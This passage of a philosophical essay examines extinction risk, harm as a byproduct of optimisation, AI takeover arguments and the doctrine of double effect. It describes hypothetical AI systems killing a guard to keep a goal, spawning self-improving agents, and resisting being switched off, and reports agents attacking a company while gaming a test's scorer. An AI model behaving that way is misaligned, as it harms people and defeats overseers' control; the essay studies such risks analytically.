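This moves the one-in-a-million limit from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000, and the one-in-ten limit from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 51,000.

A fixed development time would weaken the bound much more. If every species needed exactly 200,000 years to develop science, every scientist would find a past at least that long, and on this analysis the survival record would provide no information about the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think such a rigid timetable is implausible. At an annual risk of 1 in 10,000, a species would have about 1 chance in 485 million of lasting 200,000 years. If we allow for a species that lucky, we should also allow for one that develops science early. The archaeological record suggests that the timing can vary widely, since art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western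 Asia only about 45,000 years ago.

### Why survival still counts as evidence

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, thinks no correction was needed. He considers a simplified world in which each generation faces some chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and life survives each eruption with a known probability.

In Ćirković and colleagues' main example, each period has a 1 in 2 chance of an eruption, and the chance of surviving an eruption is 1 in 10. So 5% of periods have an eruption with survivors, and 50% have no eruption. Survivors looking back will therefore find eruptions in about 5 of every 55 periods, or 1 in 11, when the true rate is 5.5 times as high.

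Thomas accepts the arithmetic but not the lesson that survivors should multiply what they see by 5.5. Suppose we find one eruption in the last 11 generations, and want to know whether the true chance is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11:

| | If the chance is 1 in 2 | If the chance is 1 in 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Life survives all 11 generations | 0.14% | 39% |
| Survivors find exactly one eruption | 39% | 10% |
| Both | 0.05% | 3.9% |

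Among survivors, a single eruption is about four times as likely if eruptions are common, which is the effect Ćirković and colleagues noticed. But survival is about 280 times as likely if eruptions are rare. Together, these make our evidence favour rare eruptions by about 72 to 1. In general the two effects cancel, and with a long enough record the observed frequency is a good guide to the true one.

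Survivorship bias arises when someone chooses a sample because it has survived. If a researcher looks for centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, we learn nothing about the diet from the fact that none of them died young. We would learn a lot if the researcher had picked the same people at random when they were 20. Thomas imagines a Martian historian who has followed life on Earth but whose existence never depended on it. She could have watched humanity die out, so she would take its 200,000 years of survival as evidence of low risk. A human with the same information about Earth has no reason to disagree with her.

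He makes a similar objection to the four models. They assume that our species became able to study its past, then calculate what the length of the record adds. But surviving long enough to do so is evidence of low risk. If the calculation includes everything we know, the chance of developing science by now is a factor with the same value for every μ, so it cancels out and the original limits return. This holds even for the fixed timetable.

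The argument is convincing, though one part remains disputed. Fatal eruptions reduce the number of people who ever live, and some philosophers think that being one particular person is evidence about how many people there are. Thomas replies that we shouldn't have to settle that question before reasoning about chances in the ordinary way.

His conclusion also doesn't guarantee that survivors are right. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) gives the example of someone who knows nothing about the size of countries except that she was born in Monaco. On one standard starting assumption, she should be 75% confident that Monaco has more people than the United States. She has reasoned properly from an unusual piece of evidence. A species that survived terrible odds would be misled in the same way, but we need a further reason to think we are that species.

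### The claim of an extinctive pressure

*The Lethal Reality Hypothesis*, a forum essay circulating by March 2026, argues that every civilisation is subject to an "extinctive pressure", whatever particular dangers it faces. It presents AI as only one illustration, and its author warns that the full model could easily be wrong.

The central example is a monster asleep in the Pacific. Everyone accepts that it will wake in about 200 years and destroy humanity unless people cooperate and spend a large but affordable sum to stop it. The author predicts that they almost certainly won't succeed, because the cost comes now and the benefit comes much later. The essay calls this a pressure, not just a risk, for three reasons:

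- Resisting extinction takes continual effort.
- Without that effort, a civilisation drifts towards extinction.
- Those who make the effort lose out to competitors who don't, so resistance weakens over time.

The author compares this to sailing against the wind, which is possible but slow, and a boat that does it will lose if the others are free to turn round.

### Effort and drift

Much of what keeps people alive takes continual effort, but that alone doesn't show that anything is acting to counter the effort. A roof needs repairs because rain rots it, but the rain doesn't fall harder on a roof that someone has just mended. If we deflected an asteroid, the next one would be no more likely to hit us. The wind in the sailing analogy also doesn't change according to where the sailors are trying to go.

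The effort can also be worthwhile. A commenter on *Lethal Reality Hypothesis* pointed out that humanity would die out if people stopped preparing and eating food, yet nobody lists this as a threat, because hunger makes people act in time. The commenter also cited the damage CFCs do to the ozone layer as a long-term global problem that countries dealt with together, at modest cost, by banning the chemicals worldwide.

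Drift is movement that doesn't favour any outcome but tends to end in whichever set of states is larger. The claim about drift rests mainly on counting. A civilisation can fail in far more ways than it can keep going, just as a body has far more dead arrangements than living ones, so random changes will tend to ruin a civilisation. Similarly, someone who staggers at random along a narrow pier will probably end up in the water, though no step is more likely to go towards the edge than away from it.

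We can't work out how fast this happens by counting states. A commenter observed that mosquitoes are complex systems too, and by this logic they should be very easy to wipe out. They aren't, because they breed and adapt. People also repair damage and change their plans.

The essay uses the example of a 1% chance of extinction per century, which leaves a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 years and almost none of surviving 100,000. But that is about 1 in 10,000 a year, above the upper limit for natural risk. At that rate, humanity would have had roughly 1 chance in 540 million of reaching its present age. At 1 in 870,000 a year, the chance of surviving another 100,000 years would be about 89%. The essay's figure could describe the risk to a civilisation with dangerous technology, but not the risk from natural causes alone.

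Any constant risk adds up to near certainty over a long enough period, so a high total risk over 100,000 years is weak evidence of a strong force in any single year. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) identifies focusing on cumulative risk instead of the risk in each period as a common error in valuing efforts to prevent catastrophe.

A more sophisticated part of the essay concerns shocks whose effects multiply. Suppose that each decade either raises a civilisation's resources by 50% or cuts them by 40%, with equal probability. The average across many civilisations grows by 5% a decade. But one good decade and one bad one leave a civilisation with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of what it started with, so a typical civilisation shrinks while a lucky few raise the average. The author argues that rare, extreme shocks make this worse, but admits that, taken at face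 value, the argument implies that every organism and species is doomed. The argument shows that survival requires some means of recovering from shocks, but not that the shocks are aimed at anything.

The essay explains our survival so far by arguing that observers can exist only where conditions allow it, and that typical observers should expect conditions that barely do. Even if we accept this, conditions can be near a limit without moving towards it. If stars could not form with a slightly weaker nuclear force, the force would be close to a lethal value, but we would be in danger only if it were changing. *A Pin and a Balloon* compares a plane that can still fly but has too many holes to land with a tank that survived a dozen battles because every shot missed. The tank is no more fragile than any other, so we need to know how something survived before we infer that it is about to fail.

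Another commenter noted that our need to exist can't explain why so many other species have lasted for millions of years. The mammal record therefore also counts against drift being a fast-acting danger.

### What competition selects for

The claim about competition is different because it describes selection. Governments, companies and leaders vary in how much they spend on preventing disasters. If those that spend less grow faster, win more elections or take over their rivals, spending will fall across the group. Suppose two countries start with equal economies. One grows by 3% a year, and the other grows by 2% because it pays for defences that protect both. After a century the first economy is about 2.7 times as large. If the defences slowed growth by only a tenth of a percentage point, the gap would be about 10%, and other advantages could easily outweigh it.

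Competition can be a pressure in the literal sense, and it passes the test of response to disturbance. If an unusually cautious government doubles its spending, voters or rivals may force the spending back down. But competition restores the level of spending, not the probability of extinction.

In Sober's terms, there may be selection *of* reckless countries, but it is selection *for* growth or power. A country that could protect the world without spending anything would not fall behind its rivals, while one that spent heavily on causing extinction would fall behind just as a cautious one does. Extinction would be a byproduct of the competition, and no competitor would be left to benefit from it. Anthrax, by contrast, can benefit from killing one zebra as long as others come to graze.

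Competition doesn't always favour the reckless. The essay's author accepts that frequent, mild disasters would reward preparation, as infections have rewarded animals with good immune systems, but thinks these conditions are rare. Several commenters thought such conditions were common, arguing that groups that prepare for epidemics suffer fewer of them and that careless tribes and nations have often disappeared. *Slack in Cells Slack in Brains* offers a tentative example from biology. Bacteria seem to have the most free space at around the size of well-studied species such as *E. coli*. The piece's author suspects that selection favours this because spare room lets a cell make more of what it needs and hold waste safely until it can get rid of it.

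These examples apply less well to a disaster that would kill everyone. A country that stops an epidemic at its border protects itself more than its neighbours, but a country that deflects an asteroid also saves rivals that did nothing to help. If nobody deflects it, no prepared group survives to outcompete the others. One commenter doubted that selection between societies could make them more cautious, because there are too few societies. This also weakens the essay's argument about whole countries, but it matters less for companies or politicians, who are numerous and replace one another quickly.

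People may also neglect the risk of extinction without any competition. Using an economic model, *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) finds that a risk of human extinction always makes people more impatient, because it is better to consume before the end. They can partly offset the risk of their own deaths by having children, but not the risk that everyone dies. Greater impatience weakens the incentive to pay for prevention. A world government with no rivals might neglect the monster in the Pacific for this reason, so neglect alone doesn't prove that selection is occurring.

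### When the pressure is literal

Asteroids and supervolcanoes pose a risk to humanity that recurs every year, but they exert "pressure" towards extinction only in a figurative sense. An asteroid's path doesn't depend on who lives where it will land, and a near miss doesn't make the next asteroid pass any closer.

The Sun is slightly harder to classify. It is gradually growing brighter and will eventually make Earth too hot for life. "Drift" doesn't describe this well, because the trend is steady rather than a series of random shocks. The Sun would brighten in the same way if Earth had never had any life, so calling the trend "pressure" adds nothing to a forecast of the temperature, although on the broadest definition of optimisation it may resemble the ball rolling into a valley.

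The word "pressure" is literal when something varies, some variants do better by a standard, and those variants become more common as a result. Competition between countries or between species can meet these conditions. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that our lineage probably drove some other human species to extinction. If our ancestors did so by taking the food and land that Neanderthals needed, selection favoured getting food and holding land. The Neanderthals' extinction could still have been a byproduct, since a group of humans that fed itself just as well without displacing anyone would have left as many descendants.

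## Harm as a side effect of pursuing another goal

Early humans may have wiped out the Neanderthals while getting food, and a factory can kill people living nearby while making goods. Killing is not the goal of either process, but each has a goal, unlike an asteroid strike or a gas leak.

### A factory that steers towards output

Suppose a company makes 1,000 tonnes of cement a week, and its fumes kill ten people a year downwind. If a kiln breaks down, the company runs the other kilns for longer to keep up its output. If the neighbours move away, the fumes drift over empty houses and the company keeps making the same amount of cement, because it tracks output rather than deaths.

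The deaths can still return after a disturbance, because they depend on output. If the council closes one chimney, the company may send the smoke up another, and the death rate rises again as production recovers. A free filter that removed the poison without affecting the cement would test whether the company was steering towards the deaths. The company would have no reason to remove the filter, but someone using the fumes to kill the neighbours would.

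Seeking profit can also cause more harm than choosing at random would. Suppose ten fuels make equally good cement, and the cheapest gives off the most poison. A company that picks a fuel at random will choose the dirtiest one time in ten, while one that picks by price will choose it every time. If price and poison were unrelated, picking by price would be no more dangerous than picking at random. So optimisation makes a side effect worse only when the harm is linked to what the process selects for.

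### The argument about powerful optimisers

Some writers on AI have argued from the same idea that a sufficiently powerful machine could kill everyone without wanting to. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Human life depends on many variables staying within narrow ranges.
2. A strong optimiser pushes variables that its goal leaves out to extremes, whenever that produces more of what the goal counts.
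3. So a strong optimiser is likely to push something people need out of range, unless its goal protects them.

One commenter supported the first premise by listing variables such as the oxygen in the air, the sunlight reaching the ground and the virulence of viruses. People evolved under roughly the present values and would die if some of them changed very much. A process therefore doesn't have to search for a way to kill people, because many large changes to these variables would kill them.

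In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) put the second premise in mathematical terms. If a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", because the values that suit people rarely serve the objective best. If a furnace makes more steel the hotter it runs, an objective that covers only steel output does not limit the temperature to what the workers can bear. Russell compares this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for rather than what he wanted.

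*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* describes how this might happen with a machine that has no goals of its own. A user asks a language model for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. Asked for a better way, it writes a short program that would prompt the model for ideas and carry them all out. If the user runs it, the copies of the model may organise themselves into a system that improves itself, pursues paperclips and kills everyone. The model wrote the program because it had been trained to give good answers and this was a very good one, not because it planned to become such a system.

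The essay makes a similar point about existing dangers. Biologists with other aims, not terrorists planning to end humanity, discovered the secrets of DNA, and their discoveries made engineered viruses possible. The essay concludes that very strong performance on general tasks makes dangerous options available, and that an agent is only the tool that carries them out. But an agent would make a difference in the essay's own story, where nothing happens unless someone runs the program. People would find it harder to refuse if an agent were trying to get them to run it.

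*Poorly-Aimed Death Rays* supports the conclusion with an analogy. An engineer has to destroy Jupiter with a beam fired through a tunnel from a cavern under a volcano. The engineer can predict the beam's direction with 97% confidence, but at full power the small remaining error makes it graze the tunnel wall, which destroys the Earth. Shielding fails because the beam is too strong. An off switch fails because the beam kills the engineer before news of the misfire arrives. Using several beams to cancel one another's errors fails because the errors don't cancel perfectly.

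Ruthenis concludes that the hard part is building a superintelligence that works hard to avoid killing us, rather than one that merely doesn't want to kill us. He accepts that the story doesn't show that the analogy is valid.

The story is also an odd analogy for optimisation, because the beam doesn't optimise anything. Once fired, it doesn't steer towards people, just as burning methane doesn't, and a strong enough wall would stop it. The story shows that a small error can be fatal when the energy involved is enormous. Russell's premise adds that an optimiser's errors fall on things that the goal leaves out and that the optimiser can use, rather than at random.

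### Dividing a fixed supply of water

A small example shows how this works. A machine divides up to 20 units of water a day between a steelworks and a town, and its goal counts only steel. To people, each doubling of either share is worth one more point, so the total value is:

V = log₂ s + log₂ t, with s + t ≤ 20

Here s is the steelworks' share and t is the town's. The machine can't close one old pipe, which always delivers 1 unit to the town. The example is adapted from one about happiness and beauty in Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*.

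| Stage | Steelworks | Town | Value the machine counts | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, with 4 units unused | 8 | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| The machine uses the spare water | 12 | 8 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| It takes half of the town's share | 16 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| The town has only the old pipe | 19 | 1 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

The best division would be 10 units each, worth 6.64 points in total. At first the machine makes people better off, because it uses water that nobody else was using. After that, every extra unit for the steelworks comes from the town. When the machine moves the last unit, steel gains only 0.08 of a point and the town loses 1 point, but the machine moves it because it doesn't count the town's loss.

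If the residents need at least 2 units a day to survive, the final division kills them. The machine never compared the divisions by how many people would die, and it would have chosen the same one if the residents had moved away beforehand.

### Conditions for unlimited harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general result of this kind. Their model makes five main assumptions:

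- People care about a number of features of the world, and more of any feature is better.
- The features compete for limited resources, so at some point more of one means less of another.
- Each feature has a lowest possible level.
- The machine's goal leaves out at least one feature, but rises with every feature it includes.
- Optimisation is complete. Given enough time, the machine's score gets as close as we like to the highest score available, or grows without limit if there is no highest score.

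They first show that if the machine settles into a final state, every feature left out of its goal is at the lowest possible level. If the town still had water above the minimum, the machine could take some to make more steel, so it would not have settled yet.

A feature's lowest level may be quite tolerable, so the main theorem needs two more conditions. The first is compactness. For any chosen level of value, the set of feasible states at least that good must be closed and bounded, ignoring the features' lowest levels. This roughly means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worse than the chosen level. The second condition is that the lowest level of some uncounted feature is low enough.

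When both conditions hold, complete optimisation eventually brings the total value to or below any level we name. In the water example, the final value would be about −5.7 if the old pipe delivered only 1/1,024 of a unit, and about −15.7 if it delivered about a millionth. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that without compactness this result is not guaranteed for every incomplete goal.

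They illustrate the theorem with a website that recommends content. People care about its advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the goal includes only two of these. In their simulation, total value eventually falls below its starting level whichever two the goal includes.

A NeurIPS reviewer of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) summarised the theorem as roughly saying that an optimal agent can do arbitrarily badly if some region of the space is arbitrarily bad. This summary makes the result sound almost trivial, but it leaves out why the agent would enter that region. Competition for resources leads it there, even though it isn't looking for bad states. The NeurIPS meta-review also questioned whether the results apply to current real-world settings.

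The first result matters more to our question than the theorem, because people can die without value falling forever. They can die if the lowest level of something they need is fatal and a machine can gain by taking it away.

### When the loss is real

Neth finds compactness both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it doesn't guarantee that things get worse. Suppose the steelworks and the town start with 4 units each, worth 4 points in total. The machine still leaves the steelworks with 19 units and the town with 1, but the total rises to 4.25 points because the old pipe limits the town's loss.

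The compactness condition is too strong because it rules out any measure of value with a lowest possible score. For example, if nothing can score below zero, every feasible state scores at least zero, and the set of these states is unbounded when we ignore the features' lowest levels. But a machine could cut off the town's water even if there were a limit to how bad that could be.

Neth proposes two conditions in place of compactness:

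- Minimal Balance: in every best affordable state, at least one uncounted feature is above its lowest level.
- Actual Balance: some uncounted feature is above its lowest level now, and every affordable state in which it is at its lowest level is worse than the present.

Under Minimal Balance, the machine can't finish in a best state, and under Actual Balance, it finishes in a worse state than the one it started from. Actual Balance holds when the two sides start with 8 units each, because the best outcome with only 1 unit for the town is worth 4.25 points, less than the 6 they started with. Actual Balance fails when they start with 4 units each.

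The first premise of the argument about powerful optimisers is a reason to expect Actual Balance. People are alive, so the air now contains enough oxygen, and a world without oxygen would probably be worse than this one, however much steel it contained. Temperature fits the model less well because too much heat and too little both kill people, though Russell's remark covers both extremes.

Ignoring something that matters can still be harmless. Neth gives an example in which two features share a budget of 5 and only one of them is counted. Each unit of the counted feature is worth twice as much as a unit of the other, so spending the whole budget on it gives the best available result. Paramedics who think only about saving a patient's life may also ruin the carpet and still do the right thing.

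Neth also stresses that these results are about the long run and leave open how quickly the harm arrives. People could therefore let the machine run until things started to get worse, then stop it and try to improve its goal. In the water example, they would stop it once it had used the 4 spare units.

This requires people to notice when things are getting worse, which is hard if the effects are delayed. Lung disease from the cement works might appear only decades after people breathe the fumes. The machine also has to let people switch it off.

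Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider another solution, forbidding the machine from changing any feature outside its goal. It could then use the spare water but not the town's. They acknowledge that this is difficult when the features are numerous and unknown, and Neth adds that we may be unable to measure them.

### Testing the premises

Under the second premise, strong optimisation leads to extremes, but an extreme outcome doesn't show that anything was optimising. Burning methane can reach nearly 2,000°C, far hotter than people can survive, without steering towards any use of the heat.

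In *The Myth Of AI*, the essay that prompted Russell's remark, the computer scientist Lanier (2014) goes further and argues that what steers a dangerous technology hardly matters. He imagines a cheap drone that anyone can print and send out to kill people. Teenagers, terrorists, an AI or even a random process might steer a swarm of them. Lanier thinks the problem is the actuator, the part that acts on the physical world, and that people should concentrate on controlling it.

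This is a good objection to any argument that treats optimisation as dangerous by itself. A machine that works out the perfect way to divide the water but controls no valves can't take any from the town, unless it persuades someone to turn them. Lanier's point is less convincing once people start to confiscate the printers, because a system whose goal requires drones might look for replacements, while a random process won't.

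Limited optimisation may not produce dangerous extremes. A program that finds the square root of two can get the answer right to many decimal places while changing only a few numbers in a computer's memory. Its precision doesn't endanger anyone because the program can't affect much else.

The commenter who listed the variables thought that controlling any of them very precisely in the outside world would be dangerous, even if the target value were moderate. They thought that holding the oxygen in the air at exactly 21.45600% would require something extreme elsewhere, and that perfectly optimising any one variable should leave the others looking like a random draw from all possible states of the Earth. The first claim is plausible for the whole atmosphere, because controlling it would take a huge effort. But the second doesn't follow, because fixing one variable doesn't randomise the others.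 A laboratory can keep the air in a small sealed chamber at a very precise composition while the weather outside goes on as usual.

A modest target helps only if the machine stops when it reaches the target. If the steelworks needs 12 units of water a day, the machine can supply them and leave the town with 8. But if it then tries to make the supply as certain as possible, it may take the town's water as a reserve against drought.

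Some goals also depend on people. The cement company needs workers and customers, so it would lose money if its fumes killed everyone nearby. A virus that spreads between living hosts faces a similar limit. But this protects people only as far as the goal requires. A farmer who wants eggs has to keep hens alive, but not necessarily healthy or free to move. If the company could replace its workers with machines and sell its cement elsewhere, it would no longer need the people nearby to stay alive.

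The argument is therefore strongest for a machine that has wide powers, an open-ended goal, a use for the things people need, and little need for people themselves. The premises don't show that every optimiser is like this, or how likely people are to build one that is.

### Selection without a central optimiser

Another argument, known as substrate needs convergence, has a similar conclusion but does not depend on the machine's goal. According to this argument, a machine that can do most human work would eventually destroy biological life, even if it were built to protect people.

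Such a machine would consist of many parts that learned different things in different places. Some would happen to preserve or expand the hardware they ran on, and those parts would tend to last and spread. The control system would have to keep suppressing them, including those whose effects it hadn't foreseen. Proponents argue that no control system could do this forever, because it would need a model of the whole world, including itself, to predict all the consequences of its actions. Conditions would gradually come to suit machines rather than living things.

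Proponents compare this with the history of technology. Aircraft engineers have become good at preventing crashes but have put much less effort into controlling jets' effects on society and the environment. The plough increased food production but also helped bring about dense populations, rigid social classes and large-scale warfare.

If the argument is right, people would die as a byproduct of selection, not because of what the machine's goal ignored. In Sober's terms, there would be selection for expanding hardware but not for harming people, since a part that expanded hardware just as effectively without harming anyone would be equally favoured. Nobody would have chosen expansion as a goal, and choosing a better goal at the start would not prevent it.

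Critics usually reply that errors can stay small. Engineers already run complicated systems with low failure rates, failures don't always build on one another, and a more capable machine should be better at correcting errors. Proponents answer that this record is about preventing known kinds of failure, while their argument is about consequences nobody thought to look for.

The crucial premise is that the control required exceeds the most any system could have. Proponents give good reasons to think that control has limits, but these reasons don't show that the limits are too low to meet the requirement.

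Selection also needs variation that parts can pass on, and a machine could reduce this variation by checking copies of its software against the original. The human body faces a similar problem, since cells that divide faster than they should can outcompete their neighbours and form a tumour. Cancer kills many people, but the body's defences usually prevent it for decades. The argument would have to show that a machine's defences must fail, and soon enough to matter.

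Critics also object that the argument would apply to humanity, which can't foresee all the consequences of its actions either. Proponents reply that people's bodies need a healthy natural world, so people always have a reason to protect it, while machines have different needs. This difference is real, but it doesn't establish the crucial premise about control.

### Side effects and means

Harm that serves a goal differs from harm that merely accompanies it. In part of their paper, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that a machine is "efficient", meaning that it doesn't waste resources. Such a machine may reduce the diversity of content on a website, for example, but only to gain revenue or engagement, so the loss of diversity is part of how it achieves its goal.

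The water example contains both kinds of harm. Taking the town's water is a means, because the steelworks uses it. The residents' deaths are a side effect, because the machine would make just as much steel if the residents could live without water.

Suppose instead that a guard is on her way to shut off the steelworks' supply, and the machine kills her to stop her. Her death now helps the machine reach its goal, and if she had taken another route, the machine would have looked for her there. So a death can be an optimised outcome even when it isn't the final goal, as when a contract killer cares only about the fee. But the machine would have no reason to kill the guard if she quit her job, or if it could stop her just as well, and more easily, by locking a door.

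In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, causing harm as a means to another goal. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators behind METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes the attack as an offshoot of efforts to get the test's scorer to accept the agents' results.

Harm as a side effect can lead to harm as a means when the victims resist. As long as the residents cannot interfere with the steelworks, the machine gains nothing from their deaths. If they organise to take back their water, they become an obstacle, and the machine may start to track them.

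## Harm that is intended, foreseen or overlooked

A person who causes a death may have intended it, accepted it as a side effect of pursuing something else, or never thought about it. Philosophers and lawyers have long argued about how much these differences matter. Some of their tests resemble those for telling an optimised outcome from a byproduct.

### Two bombers

The philosopher Michael Bratman gave the standard example in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). Two pilots are fighting the same enemy. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school, because killing the children will terrify the population and force a surrender. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant. He knows that his bombs will also destroy the school next door and kill the children in it. After worrying about this, he has decided that the benefit of destroying the plant outweighs the harm.

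Both pilots know that the children will die. In Bratman's text, part of which appears in Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*, the two missions also do equal damage to the enemy's war effort. Bratman was less interested in whether either raid is permissible than in what it means to intend a result rather than just expect it. He thought that an intention does three things:

- It poses problems of means. Terror Bomber has to work out how to kill the children, including when the school will be full. Strategic Bomber only has to work out how to destroy the plant.
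- It rules out conflicting plans. Suppose each pilot could also order a troop movement that would lead the enemy to evacuate the children before the raid. Terror Bomber has to reject the idea because it would ruin his plan, while Strategic Bomber can go ahead.
- It guides conduct. If Terror Bomber learns in mid-air that the children have moved to another school, he will try to find them and take his bombs there. Strategic Bomber will fly on to the plant.

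Terror Bomber tracks the children, so their deaths are an optimised outcome of his raid. They are a byproduct of Strategic Bomber's raid because he doesn't track them. But intending an outcome also involves working out means and rejecting conflicting plans. A heat-seeking missile does neither, so it can track a target without intending anything.

People can also intend and cause a death without steering towards it. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm imagined a man who sets out to kill his uncle. He is so agitated on the way that he drives badly and runs over a pedestrian, who happens to be the uncle. The man intended his uncle's death, and his intention helped to cause it, but if the uncle had been on another street, the car would have missed him.

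Two people who intend the same deaths may also differ in the circumstances under which they would pursue them. Terror Bomber needs the children dead only while a surrender depends on it. If he hears that the enemy has given up, he will fly home, whereas a pilot who hated the children might not.

### The doctrine of double effect

Many people think that Strategic Bomber's raid could be permissible in a just war and Terror Bomber's could not. The doctrine of double effect is meant to explain why. It goes back to Thomas Aquinas, who argued in the thirteenth century that one act can have two effects, only one of which is intended. People who kill an attacker in self-defence may intend only to save their own lives, provided they use no more force than they need.

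According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, later versions of the doctrine sometimes permit causing a death as a side effect of pursuing a good end, but prohibit causing one as a means to that end. Traditional Catholic thinkers treat the prohibition as absolute.

Information Philosopher lists four conditions that an act must meet:

1. The final end must be justified. If the war is just, both pilots meet this condition. A pilot fighting for an unjust invader fails it, whatever he bombs.
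2. The means must be justified. Strategic Bomber's means is the destruction of a munitions plant, which is a legitimate target. Terror Bomber's means is the killing of children, so he fails.
3. The person must not intend the bad effect. Terror Bomber fails here too, but someone can fail this condition alone. Suppose a pilot has to choose between two equally useful plants and picks the one beside the school because he wants the children dead. His means is legitimate, but he intends their deaths as well.
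4. The good must be large enough to justify the harm. If the plant makes shells that would kill thousands, Strategic Bomber may pass. If it makes tent pegs, he fails, although he doesn't intend to hurt anyone.

The political theorist Michael Walzer thought these conditions were too lenient. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he added that soldiers must try to reduce the harm they foresee, even at some risk to themselves. If Strategic Bomber could attack at night, when the school is empty, Walzer would require him to do so. He would have to steer away from the deaths as well as not steer towards them.

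Philippa Foot tested the doctrine in a 1967 article that also introduced the runaway tram. A driver can steer the tram away from five people on one track towards one person on another. A judge can save five hostages from a mob by framing and executing an innocent man. Both would exchange one life for five, yet most people would let the driver turn but wouldn't let the judge execute the man. The doctrine accounts for this because the judge needs the man's death, while the driver would be glad if the person on the track escaped.

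Foot then described a case that the doctrine handles badly. A hospital can save five patients by making a certain gas, but the process releases lethal fumes into the room of another patient, whom the staff cannot move. His death helps no one, so it is a side effect, and saving five lives seems a large enough good to justify it. Yet making the gas seems wrong. Foot concluded that the duty not to harm people is stronger than the duty to help them, and that this explains the cases better than intention does. If she is right, causing a death purely as a byproduct can be as impermissible as causing one intentionally.

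Warren Quinn defended a revised doctrine of double effect in 1989. He asked whether a person deliberately involves the victims in something in order to gain from their involvement. Terror Bomber does, because he uses the children to frighten their parents, while Strategic Bomber gains nothing from the children's presence.

Quinn also separated using people from removing them as obstacles, and thought using them was harder to justify. The machine that kills a guard to keep its water supply removes an obstacle, and would be better off if she had never existed. Terror Bomber uses the children, and would be worse off if there were none to bomb.

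### Nagel on aiming at evil

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel offers a reason why aiming at harm might be especially wrong. He imagines that after a car crash on a lonely road, you run to a house to borrow a car for your badly injured friends. The owner doesn't believe you and locks herself in the bathroom, leaving her small grandchild outside. You could make her tell you where the keys are by twisting the child's arm.

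If you twist the child's arm, your immediate aim is to cause pain. If the child doesn't cry out, you have to twist harder, and if the pain fades too soon, you have to restore it. Nagel argues that to aim at an evil, even as a means, is to let it guide what you do. He thinks an evil should repel us, so a person who aims at one is moving in exactly the wrong direction. When the child asks you to stop because it hurts, the child is objecting to what you are trying to achieve.

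Nagel's description of aiming closely matches Flint's definition of an optimising system, which returns to its target when something pushes it away. Nagel adds that this kind of control is itself objectionable when the target is evil. His argument also applies to a bomber who never has to change course, as long as he is prepared to.

However, being guided by pain isn't always wrong. A doctor looking for an injury may press on different parts of a patient's leg until it hurts, then press there again to make sure. She adjusts where she presses to produce pain, but the patient has agreed and stands to benefit. Nagel's argument is stronger when the victim gains nothing and hasn't consented.

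It also explains only part of what can be wrong with killing. Strategic Bomber isn't guided by the children's deaths, but he still disregards their lives if he could warn the school without giving anything up and doesn't.

### Does Terror Bomber need the children dead?

Jonathan Bennett raised a problem for the doctrine in lectures at Oxford in 1980. Strictly, terror bombers need the enemy government only to believe that civilians have died, and to keep believing it until it surrenders. The plan would work just as well if the civilians hid in deep shelters and came out unharmed after the war. So a terror bomber could claim to intend only that the civilians seem dead, and to regard their actual deaths as an unfortunate side effect.

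Philosophers call this the closeness problem, because the deaths seem so close to what the bomber intends that he cannot deny intending them. *Plans and their Accomplishment* replies that the bomber has chosen to make the civilians seem dead by making them dead, so he does intend their deaths.

The same work accepts that this reply doesn't handle more elaborate cases. In its example, a magnate will give billions to famine relief, saving a million lives, if someone follows his instructions exactly, which start with buying a gun. If the instructions end with shooting a stranger, the person who follows them can say that the money depends on pulling the trigger, not on the stranger's death.

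Quinn's version of the doctrine avoids part of the problem. Terror Bomber may not need the children to die, but he does need to involve them in an explosion, and the explosion kills them. Critics have replied with cases in which he doesn't need to involve anyone. Suppose the enemy will surrender as soon as its instruments detect a nuclear explosion over a city. The plan would work even if the city were empty, but bombing an inhabited one still looks like terror bombing.

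Tracking helps to separate these cases. Bennett's bomber aims to make the enemy government believe that the civilians are dead. He can produce that belief only by killing them, so he will follow them wherever they go, and from their point of view he is hunting them. They would benefit from his aiming at the belief rather than at their deaths only if they could fake being dead.

The bomber who targets a set of instruments wouldn't follow people if they moved, so by the tracking test the deaths he causes are a byproduct. He may still be as much of a murderer as Terror Bomber. The test identifies what he is steering towards, so if his act is equally wrong, it must be for some other reason, perhaps how little the victims' lives count in his decision.

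### Judging the act and judging the person

Judith Jarvis Thomson thought that a person's intention doesn't determine whether an act is permissible. In *Self-Defense* (1991), she imagines a pilot ordered to bomb a town that contains both a munitions factory and a children's hospital. He asks whether he may do it. She thinks it would be very odd to answer that it depends on what he would intend when he dropped the bombs. He needs to know about the factory, the hospital and the likely effects, which he can't learn about by examining his own mind.

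T. M. Scanlon develops the idea in *Moral Dimensions* (2008). He thinks we use moral principles both to decide what to do and to criticise how someone else decided. If a pilot bombs a legitimate target because he hates the children who live beside it, he has decided in a terrible way, and we should blame him for it. But if the raid was justified, his hatred doesn't make it impermissible.

One reply is that the pilot is asking which plan he may adopt, not whether he may make a single movement of his hand, and Terror Bomber's plan commits him to hunting the children if they leave. Scanlon can accept much of this, because he allows intentions to matter when they help to predict what someone will do. On his view, the extra danger to the children makes the plan worse, and the intention matters only as evidence of that danger.

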